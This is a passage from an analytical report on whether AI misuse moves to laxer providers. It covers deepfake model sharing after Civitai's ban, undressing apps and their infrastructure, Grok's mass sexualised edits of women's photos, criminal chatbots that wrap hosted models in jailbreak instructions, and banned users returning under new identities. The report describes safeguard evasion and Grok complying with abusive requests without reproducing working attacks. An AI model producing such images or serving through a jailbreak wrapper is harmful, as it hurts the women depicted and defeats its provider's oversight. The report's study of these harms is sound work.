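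*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compares posts before and after 28 April 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN bill. For each forum category they studied, the researchers built a comparison from other categories that had followed a similar trend. After that date, the category for AI-generated material on one site received about 103 more posts a week than its comparison. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the other 50 categories, none diverged as much, which gives a p-value of 1/51, or about 0.02. Two other forums also showed increases.

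The increases are evidence against a large fall in activity, but they can't be attributed to Civitai's ban. The test date falls between Civitai's two rule changes, and a major site for deepfake pornography closed a week later. Users displaced from either site, or improvements in video models, could have increased activity on the forums. Posts about celebrities on the same site trended downwards, which would make sense if models of celebrities had become harder to find, but the change was not statistically significant.

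Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models and other tools rose briefly on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggested that the ban might have moved sharing there. Their data start on 9 June, more than two weeks after the announcement, so the rise can't be compared with levels before the announcement.

By early 2026, the archive was well established among forum users. Cui and colleagues collected 1,451 explicit models that people had shared on another part of 4chan, and 98.7 percent of the links went through a single archive of deleted models. More than half of the models depicted a particular person, nearly always a female celebrity.

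Medeiros and colleagues quote a July 2025 post in which a user said Civitai's ban on celebrity add-ons had forced people to make new ones privately. The user was downloading an add-on of one celebrity but could not find any for two others.

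## Undressing apps and Grok's image editing

An undressing app is a website, phone app or chat bot that takes one photograph of a clothed person and returns a nude version. These apps lack filters because the abuse is what they sell. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, also became a lax provider, although its image generator was a closed model. For about two weeks around New Year 2026, it edited other people's photographs to show women in bikinis and sexual poses for almost anyone who asked.

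### What undressing apps sell

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 undressing websites as a customer would have seen them in July 2024. The researchers noted what each site advertised and charged but uploaded no photographs, so the study doesn't show how well the tools worked.

Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women, and nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. Only ten mentioned that the user needed the person's consent, seven before the user made an image and three only in their terms of service. None tried to verify consent, although adult sites already check the identity of the people who appear in their videos.

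Price was hardly an obstacle. An image cost an average of 31 cents on the cheapest paid plans, and eight sites offered a free sample that was blurred or had a large watermark.

Many of the sites said they had built their tools on open-source models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) names Stable Diffusion and Flux as typical starting points but doesn't count how many sites use them. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that at least two leading sites sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Open-weight models clearly power part of this trade, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it.

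A new site may not need to run its own model. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied sold other businesses access to their tools, for between $20 and $299 a month. Closing one of these suppliers could disable several sites at once, until they found another supplier or set up an open model themselves.

### Traffic and income

Indicator, which published Mantzarlis's article, covers online deception and regularly measures traffic to undressing sites. ISD made its own counts and cites a 2023 count by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

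| Period | Sites counted | Traffic | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 services | 24 million unique visitors | Graphika |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | More than 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Top ten on ISD's list | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month | ISD |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | ISD |
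| October 2026 | The most-visited sites | More than 38 million visits | Mantzarlis |

These figures don't form a trend. ISD included face-swapping and general editing tools that lacked safeguards, which probably explains why its top ten had so many more visits than Indicator's. Indicator's two lists may also differ from each other, so traffic may not have almost quadrupled in a year. But nothing in the counts suggests that the trade has collapsed.

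In July 2025, Indicator estimated that the trade might be worth up to $36 million a year, which would buy about 116 million images at 31 cents each. The real number is probably lower, because videos cost more and some subscribers don't use everything they pay for.

### What the apps depend on

Undressing sites rely on ordinary technology companies to stay online and find customers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps eleven kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images, from training datasets to payment processors, as possible places to intervene.

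Hosting is the most concentrated of the services that undressing sites use. Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 of these sites for Indicator in July 2025 and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. In ISD's later survey, Cloudflare served 104 of 181 sites. ISD saw no suggestion that such companies knew they were serving these sites, although Lakatos and Mantzarlis had published their findings a year earlier. If Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites, many would go offline or slow down, but ISD expects that their operators could quickly move to other companies.

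Google's sign-in worked on 53 of the 85 sites. Withdrawing it would inconvenience customers, but most sites could ask for an email address instead.

Payment companies forced Civitai to ban models of real people within days, but they have less power over undressing sites. Seventeen of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found that some showed customers a normal card checkout but converted the payment into cryptocurrency, which makes it harder for card companies to identify the seller. Undressing sites also have little to lose by ignoring a payment company's rules, unlike Civitai, which had a legitimate business to protect.

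Advertising accounts for few visits despite its volume. Display ads brought 2.7 percent of visits to ISD's top ten sites, social media 3.6 percent, and search engines 25 percent. More than half were direct, for example from people who typed the address or had saved it. Removing ads and search results would therefore mostly affect new customers, while seizing a site's address would also interrupt regular customers until they learned the new one.

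Many operators have prepared for site closures. Among the 28 sites, ISD found at least 12 groups of web addresses that seemed to share an operator because they had identical site icons. Closing one website may therefore leave the business running, so counts of closed sites can make enforcement look more successful than it is.

### What Grok allowed

In late December 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photograph, tag Grok and ask for a change. Grok then posted the edited picture publicly in the same conversation. It typically refused to produce nudes but complied with requests to show the people pictured in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

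The Decoder dates the flood of such images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European watchdog AI Forensics, suggests it may have started a little earlier. Of the roughly 20,000 Grok images it analysed from 25 December to 1 January, 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing.

Three groups then estimated the volume:

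- **Genevieve Oh**, a researcher who studies deepfakes, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports.
- **The New York Times** estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.
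- **The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH)**, a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. Applied to the 4.6 million images Grok made in 11 days, that share gives about 3 million, or 11,400 an hour. CCDH put the number that appeared to show children at about 23,000, based on 101 images in the sample.

The estimates are reasonably close, given that the groups counted different things over different periods. But they don't measure how many of the sexualised images were abusive. CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some of the 3 million will have shown invented people or the users themselves.

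TechSpot compares Oh's figure with 79 images an hour on the other leading websites for such content combined, which would make Grok about 85 times larger. That probably exaggerates the difference, because undressing apps usually deliver images privately, and a count of publicly posted images would miss most of what they make. If the trade earned $36 million a year at 31 cents an image, it would sell about 3.5 million images in 11 days, slightly more than CCDH's estimate for Grok. The 3.5 million figure is a rough upper limit, but it suggests that Grok was comparable in scale to the whole undressing trade, not many times larger.

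### The restrictions and what testers found afterwards

Several governments demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok. X limited image editing to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January. It eventually blocked users worldwide from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of that kind where they are illegal.

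The restrictions on X seem to have worked fairly well. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to less than 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Charging for editing would reduce the number of images but wouldn't necessarily change what paying users asked for. The fall in the share therefore suggests that X had also tightened its filters, perhaps before it announced the change.

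xAI did not apply the same safeguards to all its products. AI Forensics found that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites reports that the app still undressed real people after 14 January. A user whom X had blocked could therefore keep using the same company's model through the app, although the result would no longer appear automatically under the woman's photograph.

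### Whether openness was the problem

The weights of Grok's image generator weren't public, so open release can't explain the surge. The people who used Grok could already have visited an undressing site or downloaded Stable Diffusion. Grok was easier because the photographs were already on X, editing them was free, and the user didn't have to find a disreputable website or install anything. A popular service without adequate filters could offer the same convenience with either an open or a closed model.

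Grok being closed did help once xAI decided to act, because the company could change what it did for every user on X within days. Open models matter more after a closed service becomes stricter, because users can move to them. Openness therefore probably affects m, the share of blocked attempts that move elsewhere, more than it affects how many people make an attempt in the first place.

The surge also shows a limitation of the formula in the first section, which treats N, the number of harmful attempts, as fixed. On X, N evidently rose when the abuse became easy. Traffic to Indicator's ten leading sites had grown by only 4 percent in the six months to October 2025, so the apps showed no sign of a similar surge beforehand. If Grok had mainly attracted existing app customers, the apps should have lost many visits in January. ISD's total for December to February shows no obvious slump, though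 it isn't broken down by month. Most of the Grok images therefore probably added to the apps' output rather than replacing it.

This suggests that if Grok had refused these requests from the start, most of its users would not have looked for another tool in those two weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users had taken one in ten blocked attempts to an undressing app (m = 0.1), and that each had done twice as much harm there because the apps produce full nudity (s = 2). Refusing would still have prevented 80 percent of the harm from the blocked attempts.

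This may not apply to other services. Part of the surge was a craze, and people may have joined in because they saw others doing it. Some people who would ask for a bikini picture also wouldn't visit a site that advertises nudes. The timing of the refusal matters too, because someone who has already made twenty such pictures knows what the technology can do and may be more willing to look for a replacement than someone who never got a first one.

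The public setting also mattered. ISD found that many requests seemed intended to humiliate the woman in front of other people, and some weren't sexual, such as one asking Grok to put a woman in a niqab. A private app doesn't provide an audience, so it is a poorer substitute for this kind of abuse, and s might be below 1.

### Where Grok's users went

ISD searched X for posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance and found more than 428,000 posted between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most appeared between the end of December and 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

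The fall shows that most people stopped asking Grok in public, but ISD counted posts and did not follow the people who wrote them, so its data doesn't show whether they gave up, lost interest or went elsewhere. The 15,000 requests in March show that some people were still trying Grok two months after the restrictions, even though it refused them and other tools were easy to find online.

Traffic to undressing sites would be a better guide if someone published monthly figures for the same sites before and after January. Mantzarlis reported a much higher total for October 2026, which could reflect users moving from Grok, but also a different list of sites, better video tools or more advertising.

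An experiment on Hugging Face some months later offers evidence of demand for unfiltered image editing. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe how AI Forensics put several image-editing demos on the site. The demos recorded visitors' requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Nothing in their names or descriptions suggested sexual use.

In one week, the demos received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in an uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent targeted a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved recognisable people.

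Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower bound, because demos advertised for sexual use would attract more such requests. But the figure could overstate the share of users who made these requests. AI Forensics deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so one person may have made many of the requests, and people who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again.

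The high share may itself be a sign of displacement. Almost any editing tool can remove a background, but people whose abusive requests are blocked by the well-known tools have to look for an obscure one, so unfiltered demos would receive a disproportionate number of those requests. Without figures from before January, however, the experiment can't show whether any of these people had come from Grok.

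AI Forensics audited popular image and video demos and found that 3 percent had code that checked the output and none had code that checked prompts or uploaded pictures.

### Lawsuits against operators and advertisers

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily used undressing sites. By June 2025, according to Chiu's office, ten sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. This is the clearest case of closures following legal action, but a site that blocks only California keeps most of its customers. Some closures might have happened anyway, since four of the 24 sites that Gibson and colleagues first identified had disappeared by July 2024, before Chiu sued.

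The closures don't seem to have shrunk the trade much. Lakatos and Mantzarlis concluded in July 2025 that some sites had shut down but the trade had adapted. One site often covered in the press had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than double its monthly average earlier that year. The ten leading sites listed by Indicator also grew slightly over the same period, although this doesn't show whether smaller sites disappeared. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*, based on monitoring up to March 2026, calls the services "tenacious and adaptive".

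In June 2025, Meta sued a Hong Kong company that it accused of advertising undressing apps on its platforms. A successful lawsuit can keep one advertiser away, but others kept running ads. Indicator counted more than 25,000 ads for undressing tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, including thousands after Meta promised to crack down. Some ads led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes, so scammers may account for part of the total. In December 2026, Mantzarlis still found ads on Meta for the platform behind one leading site.

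App stores have made more visible progress. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could remove clothes from pictures of women. The stores deleted most of them. ISD found such apps in March by searching for common terms, but the same searches returned none in June. General photo editors that people can misuse remained available. ISD did not examine whether the deleted apps' customers had moved to websites.

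### Bans on the tools

Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in the UK to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, also criminalises supplying undressing tools. On 1 April, between those two dates, ISD could reach 163 of the 181 sites it studied from the UK. That count is a useful baseline for judging the supply ban, but ISD's report, published in August, has no later count to compare with it.

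Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudification apps in the United States, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Nudification’ apps have states ‘scrambling’ to hold big tech accountable* (2026), and Pennsylvania legislators were working on their own bill in June. Minnesota's law lets victims sue providers. xAI asked a court to block the law and lost (Sunil, *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The challenge suggests xAI thought the law might apply to Grok as well as to sites that openly sell undressing tools.

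The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Act. It prohibits selling or using AI systems in the EU that generate nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that the ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against such images, so a general image editor could be illegal even if its operator never advertised it for undressing.

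On the first morning, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. Most seemed to rely on checkboxes and warnings about consent. The testers gave ten sites an AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person's photograph. No site rejected the picture over its content, and six produced a nude for free.

The test can't show whether the sites would have blocked a picture of a real person who had not consented, though nothing about them suggests they would. It is far too early to say the ban has failed. Even if it eventually closes every leading site to Europeans, most of the trade could continue, because only about a sixth of the sites' visits in October came from the EU.

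The Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. They are easier to reach than the apps' operators. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, and none was registered only in a jurisdiction with transparent ownership rules.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the authorities also cover the misuse of open-weight models. It also recommends that search engines remove all results for seized web addresses, because results for seized sites were still appearing beside the names of 26 members of the European Parliament. The second proposal is much easier to enforce than the first, because open models can be used privately. ISD describes forums where people follow guides, download open models and make the images on their own computers, which leaves no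 site for an authority to seize and no payment for a card company to block.

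## Chatbots sold to criminals

Some sellers offer criminals a general-purpose chatbot, usually for a monthly fee, and promise that it will refuse nothing. Several of these chatbots have turned out to be resold access to large AI companies' hosted models, the same models whose refusals the customers wanted to escape. Sellers who ran their chatbots on downloaded weights would need nothing from those companies.

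### WormGPT and its imitators

WormGPT, the best known of these chatbots, went on sale in mid-2023 for €109 a month. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, traced two of its cryptocurrency addresses, which received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September. That suggests fewer than a hundred customers, unless the seller also used other addresses. The researchers paid for access but never received it, and other buyers reported the same on forums. The seller later closed the project, citing media pressure.

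WormGPT was advertised as running on GPT-J, according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025). GPT-J is a small open-weight model from 2021, so anyone could have downloaded it for free. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes the apparent developers of one much-publicised criminal chatbot admitting that people could get equal or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT, or run the same open model themselves.

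In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots sold as WormGPT after the original product had ended. One was built on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) explains that the other passed requests to xAI's Grok with added instructions. A year's subscription to such tools cost around €550, according to CyberScoop reporter Johnson. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered Johnson's request for comment.

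### What ran behind the early services

For the 2024 study, Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 chatbot services from 11 sellers and obtained working copies of nine of the services. They also found 198 chatbots that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. These were on two public platforms where anyone can publish a chatbot built on another company's model.

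The researchers identified the model behind seven of the services by reading the source code of some, watching the network traffic of others and training a classifier to recognise which model had written an answer. Six used OpenAI's hosted models, and one used an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Of the 198 public chatbots, 196 ran on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The study classes the models behind four of the seven services as uncensored, but most of those four services did not use open weights. Three used older models, hosted by OpenAI, that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak.

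On 4 January 2024, OpenAI retired the two models behind these three services, and all three stopped working. It withdrew the models from everyone, so it did not have to find the sellers. By March, two more services had lost their websites, leaving four of the nine in operation. The service built on an open-weight model was still running, but so was one built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

Seven services are too few to give a reliable share for the whole trade, especially as the sample leaves out sellers who became suspicious of the researchers or took the money and sent nothing. Open-weight models were also much weaker in 2023, so sellers had more reason to rent closed ones.

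### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 study, Lin and colleagues first identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, using a broader definition than 10a Labs did, and then looked for applications that used them. They could identify the models behind 65 of the web applications advertised as uncensored in public directories of AI tools. Of these 65, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model.

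Few of the 52 seem to have been aimed mainly at criminals. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most of the 52 also let customers choose an ordinary or closed model. Almost half used a model whose licence restricts commercial use.

Lin and colleagues searched three crime forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 listings. Twenty advertised applications, and the other twelve gave instructions for running such a model at home instead of paying for a criminal chatbot. The search would have missed most services built only on hosted models, so the listings show that open-weight models are part of this trade but can't be used to estimate their share of it.

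With the free instructions, a customer with a decent computer can get most of what a seller running a downloaded model offers, without paying. Sellers can more easily charge for access to a stronger closed model, which may be why some still rent one and hide the fact.

A case from August 2026 fits this explanation. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals on the ordinary web, where Google indexed it. The seller told customers it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". But ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the code the site sent to visitors' browsers listed its suppliers. Grok handled most requests, and the service rented two open-weight models through an intermediary. It also offered Claude for long documents, though the code didn't show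 how the seller got access to it.

ThreatDown sells security products, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but the supplier list is strong evidence. The chatbot also identified itself as Grok when asked, which is much weaker evidence because its operators could make it give any answer. The operators claimed on the site that it had more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If both numbers are right, users had sent about eight messages each on average, so many were probably trying it out.

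The Russian security company BI.ZONE gives the largest estimate for open weights. Its *Dark AI* (2026) analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites. It estimated that about 70 percent of the uncensored models created for criminal purposes were fine-tuned open models and 30 percent were public models with a jailbreak prompt already installed.

| What the researchers examined | Closed hosted models | Open-weight models |
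|---|---|---|
| Seven services from 2023 (Lin and colleagues) | Six services | One service |
| Two chatbots sold as WormGPT in 2025 (Cato Networks) | One, on Grok | One, on Mixtral |
| Models for criminal use, June 2026 (BI.ZONE) | About 30%, if "public" means hosted | About 70% |
| One service, August 2026 (ThreatDown) | Grok for most requests, Claude for some | Two rented models |

BI.ZONE doesn't explain how it identified each model. If it relied on sellers' descriptions, some of the models it lists as open may be resold hosted ones, like the service that ThreatDown examined. The table is therefore uncertain evidence of a move towards open weights, though such a move would make sense given how much open models have improved.

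### Who can cut a seller off

A seller who rents a closed model sends every customer's requests through accounts that the model's developer can inspect and close. This can make the seller easier to detect than a single abuser. The service that ThreatDown examined put the same instructions in front of every request, so a provider that knew the wording could search for it. Closing the account would cut off all the seller's customers at once, even if the provider did not know who they were.

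That only helps if the provider checks for misuse. xAI's model powered one criminal chatbot in February 2025 and another in August 2026, more than a year after journalists had asked the company about the first. A banned seller can also open a new account, use someone else's access or switch to a different supplier. The service in ThreatDown's report already used several suppliers. ThreatDown adds that each company involved sees only its own part of the service, so the payment processor, for example, knows that someone paid but not what they bought.

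A seller who runs open weights on their own computers avoids this risk, because no model developer receives the requests. Police can still seize the computers, and web hosts and payment companies can refuse to serve the seller. But sellers often find other hosts and payment companies, as the operators of the undressing sites have.

Renting an open-weight model falls between the two. The hosting company can inspect requests and close the account, but the seller can then rent the same model from a competitor. A seller who loses access to Grok has far fewer other places to get it. Publishing weights therefore makes bans less effective even against sellers who never download them.

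Neither study by Lin and colleagues followed customers after a service closed. New criminal chatbots were still appearing in June 2024, five months after OpenAI retired the two models, so customers had alternatives. However, several earlier sellers had taken payment and delivered nothing, and Hughes and colleagues noticed more scams of this kind in 2026, often involving fake offers of access to Claude. Fear of being scammed might deter some people from replacing a chatbot they have lost, though nobody has measured this.

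### Whether criminals are turning to open models

In June, ReliaQuest (2026) wrote in its annual report on AI-powered cybercrime that criminals' preference had shifted towards uncensored open-weight models. According to the company, forum users complain that guardrails on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT interrupt their attacks and that jailbreaks work inconsistently. They regard open models as less capable but more predictable. Open models also run privately on the user's own computer, so no cloud provider can end a session halfway through a task.

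This is one of the most direct claims of displacement in AI, but little published evidence supports it. ReliaQuest's announcement quotes forum members but gives no count of users or posts. One member called GPT models "unusable for a long time now", and another wrote that "even the smartest model will be useless for our purposes" without a way round its restrictions. Both were frustrated, but neither quotation shows that the writer had moved to an open model. ReliaQuest sells security services, and the announcement promotes AI-based defence.

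BI.ZONE's counts seem to suggest the opposite. More than 77 percent of the posts it analysed were about bypassing restrictions on public models, and 22 percent were about uncensored ones. But posts are a poor measure of use, because jailbreaks for hosted models stop working and people have to ask for new ones, while someone who has set up a model at home may have no further questions.

Academic studies of crime forums offer a better check because they use larger or more carefully selected samples. Hughes and colleagues used data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre to collect 97,895 forum threads that started between November 2022 and December 2025 and mentioned AI-related words. Many had little to do with AI. Two researchers read about 3,200 of the threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 others.

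Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of purpose-built criminal chatbots had declined since early 2024. Much of it had consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future, with little sign that anyone found the chatbots useful. Users turned mainly to jailbreaking mainstream models. Jailbreaking became harder from late 2024, as new jailbreaks usually stopped working within a week.

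Discussion then moved towards established jailbreaks for offline open models, which keep working because the model never changes. Users complained that these models were weaker and slower and needed a lot of computing power. This supports ReliaQuest's account of why people might move and what they give up. But Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails on hosted models were making large-scale criminal use harder for beginners.

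The researchers later extended their data to July 2026. The main change that year was the widespread adoption of Claude by forum users for programming, much as ordinary developers adopted it. They used it mostly for routine code that supported a criminal business, not for malware. A shop selling stolen passwords needs similar software to one selling shoes, so requests for that code contain little that would trigger a refusal. In the formula from the first section, b (the share of attempts that a safeguard blocks) is close to zero for such tasks, so few people need to move to a laxer provider.

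*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) also covers more selective forums, including some that require an invitation. It examines 163 conversations from January to July 2025, chosen in collaboration with a company that monitors such sites. Participants were curious about both legal and criminal AI tools, but doubted how well the tools worked and worried about their own security. Worries about security could push people towards local models even when a hosted model would answer.

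Forum posts can't settle whether malicious users move to laxer providers, because criminals who succeed have little reason to describe their methods to strangers. Flashpoint, another security company, reports that by the first half of 2026 criminals could run customised models on their own systems without consulting developers or buying access on forums. If so, the criminals who moved most successfully would be the hardest for researchers to detect.

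Some capable attackers evidently haven't needed to move to laxer providers. Lawfare describes one hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in attacks on at least 14 companies. It also reports that open-weight models are speeding up expert attackers' work but can't yet run a whole campaign on request. None of these sources tracks what individuals did after a refusal, so they don't provide an estimate of m, the share of blocked attempts that move.

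### What a blocked user gives up by moving

Malicious users can move to a laxer provider for little money. The cheapest paid plan on the service that ThreatDown examined cost $12.99 for about 200 messages, and BI.ZONE found subscriptions to uncensored models from $6 a month. The larger drawback is usually having to use a less capable model.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary by task. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in October 2026 that they were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as good at narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released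 in February.

These figures are for the best open-weight models. Smaller models that people can run at home lag further behind, so a blocked user may have to choose between using one of those and renting a larger model, which may expose their requests to the hosting company.

### Why a constant lag gives only a delay

Suppose in January a closed model becomes the first that can carry out a certain kind of attack, and open-weight models always stay six months behind. From January to June, safeguards on the closed model can keep this ability from people who have no other way to get it. Once an open-weight model has the same ability in July, anyone the closed model refuses can use the open one instead, and s (the relative harm of a moved attempt) rises close to 1 for this attack.

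The lag is still six months. By July, the closed model can do harder things that open models won't manage until the following January, and safeguards still matter for those. At any given time, the lag protects against roughly the newest six months of progress, but protection against a particular attack ends once open models can help with it.

Actual progress is less regular than a fixed lag suggests. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would catch up in October or November. Matching such a large jump might take longer, or a single strong release might close the gap sooner.

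A delay can still prevent harm permanently if defenders use it. A software company with access to the strongest closed model can look for flaws in its own products and fix them before criminals have an equally capable open model. Once customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them, however good open models become. But many organisations install updates late or never, so some of the benefit will be lost.

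### Why the gap hardly matters for phishing

Tests of the early services support the expectation, described in the first section, that a weaker model is good enough for phishing emails. In a 2024 study, Lin and colleagues found that the service built on an open-weight model produced a readable phishing email in 87 percent of attempts. The three services built on GPT-3.5 did so in between zero and 50 percent. The most reliable service, at 100 percent, used an older OpenAI model.

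The weaker model was a greater handicap for writing malicious code. Only 21 percent of the open-weight service's attempts produced code that compiled into a runnable program, compared with 52 to 65 percent for the three services that used older OpenAI models. None of the services, open or closed, produced a working attack on either of the two software flaws that the researchers tested.

Readable emails don't necessarily fool people. When 83 participants judged a mixture of messages, they recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails but only 69 percent of phishing emails written before such chatbots existed. They also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing, so they may have been unusually suspicious. The researchers attribute the difference to the emails' approach, since most of the chatbots' emails pressed readers for personal information or money, while most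 of the older ones invited readers to make contact or open an attachment. A fraudster could just as easily ask an open-weight model for emails like the older ones.

Writing the messages is also only part of the work, and fraudsters already share ready-made scripts. The sender still has to get the messages past spam filters and collect the money without being caught. A stronger model might help someone who wants software to research each victim and keep up a convincing conversation for weeks.

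## Users banned by OpenAI and Anthropic

Posts on crime forums rarely show what someone did after a refusal or a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes find out, because the person comes back or another company recognises them. Both publish threat reports about people they have banned and how those people used their models. The companies choose the cases and have an interest in looking vigilant, so the reports can show that something happened but not how often.

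### Several models in one operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that people banned from ChatGPT increasingly seem to use other companies' models as well. This counts as displacement only if they use those models for something ChatGPT blocked, but they often seem to want them for a different task.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most profiles belonged to invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these characters, who talked to at least 25,000 users. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to take part, and a third model edited pictures. Claude doesn't generate images, so the studio would have needed another model for those even if Claude had no safeguards.

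OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case in which the reason for using a second provider is less obvious. A user who was probably in Russia used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics and to write prompts for generating images with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT can make images itself, and nothing in the case suggests that it had refused to.

In another case, people using Chinese-language accounts had ChatGPT write phishing emails and help with malware, and asked it how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. They asked this before they were banned, so the ban can't explain their interest in DeepSeek, though earlier refusals might.

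### Returning after a refusal or a ban

To identify displacement, a researcher needs to know the order of events, which is fairly clear in one of OpenAI's cases. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Around the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

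The user also described teams that ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers, which OpenAI could not confirm. But an organisation with hundreds of staff can plan a smear campaign without AI, so people may have done the planning themselves after the refusal. The campaign achieved little. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views.

The Russian influence operation Stop News returned to OpenAI after the company exposed it in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI reported banning a new set of accounts that were trying to continue the operation. The operators made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and used it mostly for text, including video prompts apparently intended for another company's model. OpenAI could not tell which model made the finished videos, one of which had 63,300 views. There is no evidence that the earlier ban caused the switch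 to video.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also found the same people independently. In 2024, OpenAI stopped an influence operation it named A2Z. The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation that turned out to be linked to the same actor. OpenAI calls this a striking illustration of how abusers can hop between models. The order of the discoveries is consistent with the actor moving to Claude after a ban, but OpenAI doesn't say when the actor first used Claude, and they may have used both companies' models all along.

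The same uncertainty applies to a case in Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. The tweets were meant to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans.

The best-documented case of a banned user returning involves a platform that gave life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Some of its customers were virologists, and one project aimed to give a virus new or stronger properties. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator regained access within days and was soon using accounts under new identities.

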